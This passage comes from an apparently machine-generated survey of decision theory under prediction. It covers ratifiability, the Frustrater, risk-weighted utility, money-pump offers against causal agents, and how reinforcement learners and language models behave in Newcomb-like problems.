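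Armendt agrees with Joyce about regret but drops his requirement that deliberation reach equilibrium. He holds that causal decision theory correctly evaluates the options at every moment, given what the agent believes then. So it is rational for Mary to shoot if she has to act while she still puts the chance of a lesion at 20%, and to refrain if she has to act just after concluding that she probably has the lesion. Further deliberation is sometimes not worth the time. Joyce would accept that stopping early can be rational in such cases, so the two differ mainly over an agent who could have kept deliberating without any loss but didn't.

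In practice the three views give similar advice. Few people could work out that Mary should be at 7/22, and Armendt advises anyone who recognises this kind of problem to just pick. He thinks Arntzenius and Joyce could both endorse that as a rule of thumb. None of the three can agree with Egan that refraining is the only rational choice.

### Coins and envelopes

"Just pick" is harder to accept when a third option looks better than either of the unstable ones. Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) adds a merchant to the Damascus story who, for a small fee, will choose the city by tossing a coin that Death cannot predict. With life worth 10, the toss is worth 5 minus the fee. Lu explains in *On Dicing with Death* why a causal agent never pays. Death is in one city or the other, so U(Aleppo) and U(Damascus) always add up to 10, and at least one of them is 5 or more, which is better than the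 toss. Weirich had already noticed that causal decision theory rejects the mixed act once there is a fee, and Ahmed took this to refute the theory. If Death is right 90% of the time, people who choose a city themselves survive 10% of the time, compared with 50% for people who pay for the coin.

Lu defends the causal verdict by asking how Death can predict a person's choices so well but not a coin toss. Lu argues that once this is explained, it is no longer clear that paying for the coin toss is sensible. But a predictor who knows people well and cannot foresee a truly random event seems coherent, and Ahmed's case requires little more than such a predictor.

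The Frustrater, from Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, replaces the coin with a certain gain. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes:

| Predicted choice | Box A | Box B | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $100 | $40 |
| Box B | $100 | $0 | $40 |
| Envelope | $50 | $50 | $40 |

Whatever the agent believes, U(A) and U(B) add up to 100, so at least one box is worth 50 or more and the envelope is never ranked highest. But Spencer and Wells think the envelope is the only rational choice. In their everyday version, a commuter can take a ferry or one of two highways. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which highway is faster varies from day to day, and other commuters tend to think as she does.

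A causal decision theorist might answer that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem also end up richer, and that this doesn't make them rational. Spencer and Wells, who take both boxes themselves, reply with a variant in which the agent presses one of two buttons with either hand. A predictor puts $100 behind the button it expects the agent not to press, and using the right hand adds $5. The predictor is right about 90% of right-handed presses but only half of left-handed ones, so right-handers average $15 and left-handers $50. One-boxers get rich in Newcomb's problem because more money is available to them when they choose, but in this variant everyone has exactly $105 available, so the left-handers' higher average can't be explained that way.

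That verdict conflicts with the principle that one should never choose an option that does worse than another in every state. Whichever button has the money, pressing a given button with the right hand is $5 better than pressing it with the left. Spencer and Wells must therefore reject the principle, and with it the standard argument for taking both boxes. They offer a different argument, on which U can guide a choice only if there is an option that the agent can know has the highest U, and can still know this on the supposition that she takes it. Taking both boxes meets this condition in Newcomb's problem. No option meets it in the Frustrater, so they conclude that the agent there has no duty to maximise U.

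### Is the envelope just the cautious choice?

A simpler explanation of the envelope's appeal is that many people dislike risk. Solomon (2025) develops this explanation in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, using Lara Buchak's risk-weighted version of expected utility. On this theory, an option's value is the value of its worst outcome plus the gain from each step up to a better outcome, with each gain multiplied by r(p). Here p is the probability of doing at least that well, and r is a function that reflects the agent's attitude to risk. Solomon uses r(p) = p². If the agent gives probability 0.5 to the prediction "envelope" and 0.25 to each box, a box is worth 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25, so the envelope, at 40, is better.

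If such an agent keeps deliberating and believes the predictor is right 90% of the time, she reaches an equilibrium at which she is about 85% likely to take the envelope. Solomon concludes that the Frustrater poses no new problem and only combines two old ones, instability and risk aversion. Causal decision theorists who think risk aversion is rational can take the envelope. Those who don't can dismiss the intuition that favors taking it, as they dismiss other risk-averse intuitions.

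The same approach helps with a follow-up by Jack Spencer. An agent can enter one room and receive $35, or enter another, where she faces the Frustrater and can take either a box or an envelope containing $40. A risk-neutral causal agent expects that she would take a box in the second room and probably find it empty, so she chooses the $35. A causal agent cautious enough to take the envelope enters the second room.

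Still, risk aversion does not always favor the envelope. A risk-averse agent who is sure that the predictor expected her to take the envelope will take a box, since both boxes then hold $50. Solomon accepts this and claims only that taking the envelope can be rational. The result also depends on the stakes. If the money in the boxes is doubled to $200, then with r(p) = p² at least one box is always worth 50 or more, so the risk-averse agent again takes a box. She would take the envelope only if she were more averse to risk.

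Caution also doesn't help in Dicing with Death, as Solomon points out, because the coin is as risky as the cities. It helps somewhat in Murder Lesion. With the same risk function, Mary's equilibrium chance of shooting falls from 32% to about 13%. Shooting is worth −4.4 on her initial beliefs but about 5.7 once she has decided to refrain, so refraining is still not ratifiable.

### Measuring how far an option fails

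Another response is to treat ratifiability as a matter of degree. Mary cannot avoid regret, but she can choose the act that she would have less reason to regret. An option's margin over an alternative, in the notation used for the causal test, is

U(A | A) − U(B | A)

A ratifiable option never has a negative margin. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow proposes preferring A to B when A's margin over B exceeds B's margin over A. David Barnett, who defends a similar theory, calls the margin "graded ratifiability". For Mary, refraining has a margin of −7.8 and shooting has a margin of −16.7, so on Gallow's proposal she should refrain.

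Gallow defends the rule by arguing that evidential decision theory counts the wrong kind of news. An agent should consider what her act indicates about how much good it would do, and ignore what it indicates about how good the world already is. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is good news only about what the predictor has already provided. The rule also does not depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each act, so its recommendation does not change while she deliberates. In Dicing with Death, with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, it recommends the coin for any fee below 2. Gallow accepts that the rule will sometimes favour an unratifiable option over a ratifiable one, and in unusual cases an option that does worse than another in every state.

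Spencer's objection is that the rule takes the envelope for the wrong reason. Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, double the sum in the boxes and leave everything else alone. With a perfect predictor in the last three rows, the margins are:

| Problem | Margins | Gallow's rule favours |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box −1,000; both boxes +1,000 | Both boxes |
| Murder Lesion | Shoot −16.7; refrain −7.8 | Refrain |
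| Frustrater | A box −40; envelope −10 | Envelope |
| Frustrater with $200 | A box −40; envelope −60 | A box |
| Frustrater with $200,000 | A box −40; envelope −99,960 | A box |

An agent who takes a box still gets nothing, however much money the predictor has put in the other one. Gallow's rule has a rationale for the switch, since someone who takes the envelope now passes up $100 in each box instead of $50. But if the envelope was the right choice because the predictor makes sure that anyone who takes a box gets nothing, that reason is just as strong now.

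### Can one take both boxes and the envelope?

Borchert and Spencer doubt that any theory can vindicate both taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and taking the envelope in the Frustrater. They combine the two problems. The agent can take box A, box B or the envelope, or pay $20 for the envelope. The boxes hold $200 between them, divided as before, and a second predictor has added $40 to the envelope and to each box if it expected her to pay. Net of the $20, the payoffs are:

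| Predicted choice | Box A | Box B | Envelope | Pay for the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 0 | 200 | 40 | 20 |
| Box B | 200 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Envelope | 100 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Pay for the envelope | 140 | 140 | 80 | 60 |

Paying resembles taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because it costs $20 in every state and is a sign of an extra $40. Someone who takes both boxes in that problem should therefore refuse to pay. If they also take the envelope in the Frustrater, they should refuse the boxes here too. Together, these two choices support taking the envelope without paying.

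But that option has neither the highest V nor the highest U. With perfect predictors, V is 60 for paying, 40 for the envelope and 0 for a box. U is always 20 higher for the envelope than for paying, and at least 60 higher for one of the boxes than for the envelope. The envelope doesn't have the highest weighted average of V and U either. If V gets more than half the weight, paying beats the envelope, and otherwise one of the boxes does. Gallow's rule selects a box.

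Spencer's earlier theory recommends paying. It starts from a full description of the states and, if no option is best on the supposition that the agent takes it, moves to coarser descriptions that leave out more and more of the past. Borchert and Spencer show that what the theory recommends here depends on how the predictors divide their work. If one predictor fills the envelope and the other fills the boxes, with every payoff unchanged, the theory recommends taking the envelope for free instead of paying.

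Their argument assumes that if choosing the envelope is right in each of the two simpler problems, it is right in the combined one. A defender of both intuitions could deny this, but would then need to explain why combining the problems gives the agent a reason to pay $20 for an envelope she could have had for nothing, or to take a box she expects to find empty.

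## What happens when AI agents predict themselves or are predicted?

Reliable predictors of human choices are rare, but a computer program can be easy to predict. Anyone who has the code of a deterministic program can run a copy and see what it will choose. If the program randomises, they can run the copy many times and estimate how often it takes each option. A program may also have evidence about its own choice before making it. For example, a language model that writes out its reasoning can take its tentative answer into account, and it may have information that it is dealing with a copy of itself.

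### What trial-and-error learners settle on

People can also learn to anticipate a program by watching it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) gives the example of a trial in which a self-driving car switches at random between careful and aggressive days. Other drivers can't tell which day it is, so they treat the car the same on both, and careful driving probably does better because it causes fewer accidents. But once drivers know that such cars are always careful, they may start cutting in front of them, which makes careful driving slower than it was in the trial. There are reports of people bullying cautious self-driving cars.

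In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour based on the rewards it receives. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The standard theory assumes that rewards depend only on the situation and the action. Bell and colleagues let rewards depend on the policy too, and call the result a Newcomblike decision process.

They study learners that keep an estimate, Q, of how much reward each action brings. When there is only one situation, a learner that takes an action and receives reward r revises its estimate for that action by

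new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × r

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast it learns. It usually takes the action with the highest Q, but sometimes tries others.

Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner's action probabilities converge, its final policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the policy ever takes has the highest expected reward when the environment responds to that policy. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually almost always takes the action it rates highest. If another action were better under the final policy, the learner would eventually rate that action higher and move away from the policy.

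This rules out the best policy in Newcomb's problem. In their version, the predictor foresees the policy. If x is the probability of taking one box, the expected rewards are

one box: 10x

both boxes: 5 + 10x

the policy as a whole: 5 + 5x

Always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. But whatever the policy, taking both earns 5 more than taking one, so a learner that compares actions can only settle on taking both. Its occasional experiments, like the slips between decision and act in Jeffrey's test, show what the other action would earn while the prediction stays the same. A learner that stops experimenting can get stuck taking one box, because it no longer finds out what taking both would earn.

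In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy, going to each city half the time, is also the best one. It earns 5 on average because Death foresees the policy but not the action drawn from it, while always going to the same city earns 0. An epsilon-greedy learner, a common type, can never settle on this even split. It takes its top-rated action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise experiments. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the learner currently favours Aleppo. Aleppo then earns 1 on average and Damascus earns 9, so the learner's estimates shift until it favours Damascus, and then the reverse happens. Even if it spends half its time favouring each city, it earns only 1.8 on average, because Death always knows which city it currently favours.

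Another type of learner, softmax, can mix its actions more evenly. It is more likely to choose an action the higher that action's Q. As its "temperature" falls, it favours the action with the highest Q more strongly and experiments less. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of the problem in which going to Aleppo earns 5 instead of 0 when Death expects it. If a is the probability of going to Aleppo, the expected rewards are 10 − 5a for Aleppo and 10a for Damascus. They are equal when a is 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best, earning about 6.7 on average.

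Each cooling schedule was simulated at least 20,000 times. A run counted as a success if the learner's estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds, since a learner stuck on Aleppo would earn only 5. The learners succeeded reliably only when the temperature fell slowly enough.

Bell and colleagues proved that every problem in which rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy has a ratifiable policy, but they also constructed a three-action problem in which softmax learners that cool slowly cannot converge to it. In a simpler case, a learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses each move with the same probabilities as the learner does. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. If the learner mostly plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper becomes the best reply. Once the learner shifts to paper, scissors becomes the best reply, and then rock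 again. In five simulated runs, epsilon-greedy learners kept cycling through the moves, and each cycle took longer than the last. Five softmax runs didn't settle either. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither type of learner ever converges in this game.

These results concern simple learners in artificial problems. Bell and colleagues expect most real situations to resemble these problems only partly. For example, most of what surrounds a self-driving car responds to the car's actions and not to its policy. They also left open whether similar results hold for methods that adjust a policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action.

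### Making money from an unstable agent

Instability can also cost an agent money. Suppose Death predicts perfectly, and a bookmaker offers the man a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. He must decide about the ticket and the city together. He starts out 99.99% sure that he will stay in Damascus, and therefore that Death will be there. Aleppo then seems almost perfectly safe and the ticket seems worth nearly $11, so he buys it and leaves for Aleppo. On the way, he realises that Death must have foreseen this. The ticket is now worthless to him, so he sells it back for $0.01, and the bookmaker has made $0.99.

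Even if he deliberates until he reaches equilibrium, he then gives himself a 50% chance of survival in either city, so he values the ticket at $5.50 and still buys it. That price is too high if Death can foresee how his indecision will end. An evidential agent refuses the ticket, since the probability of survival is zero given either choice.

The ticket is a bad buy only if Death is right more than about 91% of the time. The book is 90% reliable, so the ticket is worth $1.10 even to a man who has already made his choice. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that works with a much weaker predictor. A seller has two boxes, and a buyer may buy one for $1 or buy nothing. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

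Whichever box the buyer chooses, it contains the money with probability 0.25, so he loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). An evidential agent therefore buys nothing. But at least one of the boxes must contain $3, so, as in the Frustrater, the buyer's present beliefs always give at least one box a probability of 0.5 or more of containing the money. The U of buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so a causal agent buys it, although he could have declined and lost nothing.

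A causal decision theorist might object that −$0.25 is an evidential expected value, so relying on it begs the question. A second version of the offer avoids this objection. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday, but he can't commit himself in advance, so on Monday he treats the purchase like any other future event. His own causal calculation then gives an expected loss of $0.25. He pays the $0.20 to avoid it, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

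Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies a causal decision theorist could make. One is that a true causal agent would be too unpredictable for the seller. But the seller only has to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. At least one box then has a U of $0.125 or more, but a buyer loses $0.10 on average. A website that plays rock-paper-scissors against people reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program whose code the seller has read, it can't be unpredictable to her at all.

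A buyer who chooses a box by tossing a coin finds $3 half the time and gains $0.50 on average, provided the seller can't foresee the result. But standard causal decision theory never requires him to toss it, because tossing never has a higher expected value than buying the better of the two boxes. Requiring a ratifiable choice would lead him to use the coin in the original offer, but the seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise. No option is then ratifiable. If he decides to toss the coin, he should expect empty boxes and prefer to buy nothing, but if he decides to buy nothing, he should expect full boxes and prefer to buy one.

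Another response is that an agent can reasonably disagree with its later self. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would pay before the prediction to be bound to take one box, but would take both afterwards because it can no longer influence what is in the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this defence for Newcomb's problem but not for their own case, because the seller made her prediction before Monday and the buyer's influence over the boxes is the same on both days.

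A more promising repair replaces the buyer's single set of probabilities with several. The first box is probably empty according to one set, and the second is probably empty according to another. He judges each option by the set that gives it the lowest expected value, so he buys nothing. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since that is better on every set. This would change causal decision theory substantially but preserve the reasoning that leads to two-boxing.

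### Choosing a policy instead of an act

The buyer could also avoid paying on Monday by choosing a plan for both days and sticking to it, since refusing everything beats paying $0.20. But this doesn't help with the single offer, where there is no earlier decision at which to make a plan. Planning this way also makes trivial details matter. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent who decides whether to eat a peppermint the day before a predictor scans him. If he must follow the plan he would have chosen at his first decision, he takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but he would take both if he had never had the peppermint decision to make.

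Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory, whose recommendation does not depend on when the first decision happened. The theory treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure and recommends the output that would lead to the best results wherever that procedure is used. If Death predicts the man by working through the same procedure, its output determines where he goes and, usually, what the book contains. With a 90% reliable book and a travel cost of 1, Damascus scores 1 and Aleppo scores 0, so he stays in Damascus. Expecting to stay doesn't make Aleppo look better, because the theory doesn't evaluate going to Aleppo with the prediction held fixed.

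In this case functional decision theory gives the same scores as evidential decision theory, but the two theories differ when a correlation does not run through the decision procedure. In Murder Lesion, the correlation between the lesion and Mary's choice doesn't run through her reasoning, so functional decision theory seems to treat the lesion as causal decision theory does. If so, the instability returns.

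The updateless version of the approach also takes into account why Death gave a warning at all. Suppose that each day there is a 1% chance of a fatal accident awaiting the man in Damascus and an independent 1% chance of one awaiting him in Aleppo. Death warns him only if he will still die after hearing the warning. If he always stays, he dies only on the 1% of days when there is an accident in Damascus. If he flees whenever he is warned, he dies when there is an accident in Aleppo. He also dies when there is one only in Damascus, because Death gives no warning and he stays there. His daily risk is then about 2%, so staying is the better policy, even though fleeing seems natural once he has heard the warning.

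Critics reject the way the theory treats predictions. Schwarz defends the usual causal argument for taking both boxes, even though people who take one tend to end up richer. In Death in Damascus, too, the entry in Death's appointment book is already fixed, and a man who is about to stay in Damascus has good reason to think he would be safer in Aleppo. A defender can reply that if the predictor has run a copy of a program, the program can't give a different answer from the copy. But the copy ran earlier, and nothing the program does now affects what the copy did. The theory also has to explain what would follow if a deterministic procedure gave an output that it does not give, which is mathematically impossible.

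A program can also choose between policies without settling this dispute. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that scores whole policies and picks the best. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. When the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, it judges a policy by its worst expected result.

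Aryal and colleagues report testing their agent with a predictor in Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the other. With a 90% accurate predictor, a policy that takes one box with probability p earns an average of 2 + 7p dollars, so always taking one box is best. The agent did so whenever accuracy was above 55%, the point at which the best policy changes. They also state that the method performs optimally in Death in Damascus, but they show no data.

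The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn in this test and no need for worst-case reasoning. It succeeded because it compared policies, whereas the learners that Bell and colleagues studied compare actions under their current policy. A causal decision theorist could accept the result because the predictor reads the policy, so the choice of policy influences the prediction. The disagreement is about an agent that chooses after the prediction is made.

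### What language models choose

Researchers have mostly studied how language models respond to Newcomb's problem and to prisoner's dilemmas against similar opponents. In *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal set of tests from early 2026, all seven models said they would take one box. The tester then reduced the million dollars to $1,001. With a 99% accurate predictor, V is now about $991 for one box and $1,010 for both, so an evidential agent should switch to taking both, but only two models did. The tester asked each model the questions only a few times, and the wording may have influenced the answers.

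In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test. They told nine models how similar they were to their opponent in a prisoner's dilemma, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and not at all above that. Some models responded to the similarity scores even when the scores were random noise, so cooperation doesn't show that a model has found a real correlation between its choice and its opponent's.

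Other tests measure what models know and which theory they favour. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports results from DTBench, which has 407 multiple-choice questions on reasoning about Newcomb-like problems and 130 on attitudes. According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory more. Such attitudes can be hard to measure. One question asks whether an assistant must warn a programmer that her code will produce an agent that behaves more like a causal decision theorist. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model, points out that "no" counts as the causal answer but obviously depends on other things too.

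Training can change these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. The training scored each answer against the others in its group and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If a fraction c of a large group cooperates, cooperating earns 2c − 1 and defecting earns 2c, so training always favours defection. But the group's average is c, which falls from 1 to 0 as cooperation disappears. A learner in Newcomb's problem faces the same pressure to take both boxes, although Kimi's training adjusted its policy directly.

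After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential to the causal side and two moved the other way. The researchers note that companies are very unlikely to train their models on games exactly like this, and that the effect may be much weaker in more realistic training.

One transcript from early in the training shows the model using its own expected choice as evidence. It first concludes that defecting is better whatever the other player does, then that cooperating is better because a copy will choose as it does. It goes back and forth several times before choosing to cooperate. The man in Damascus also wavers, but he uses causal reasoning throughout, while the model switches between causal and evidential reasoning. Defecting is ratifiable in a prisoner's dilemma, so causal reasoning alone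 would have settled on it.

None of these results shows whether a language model's preference would reverse in an unstable problem as it became more confident about what it would choose. Researchers could test this by giving a model a problem like Death in Damascus, asking it how likely it is to choose each city, and checking whether its preference changes as those probabilities change.
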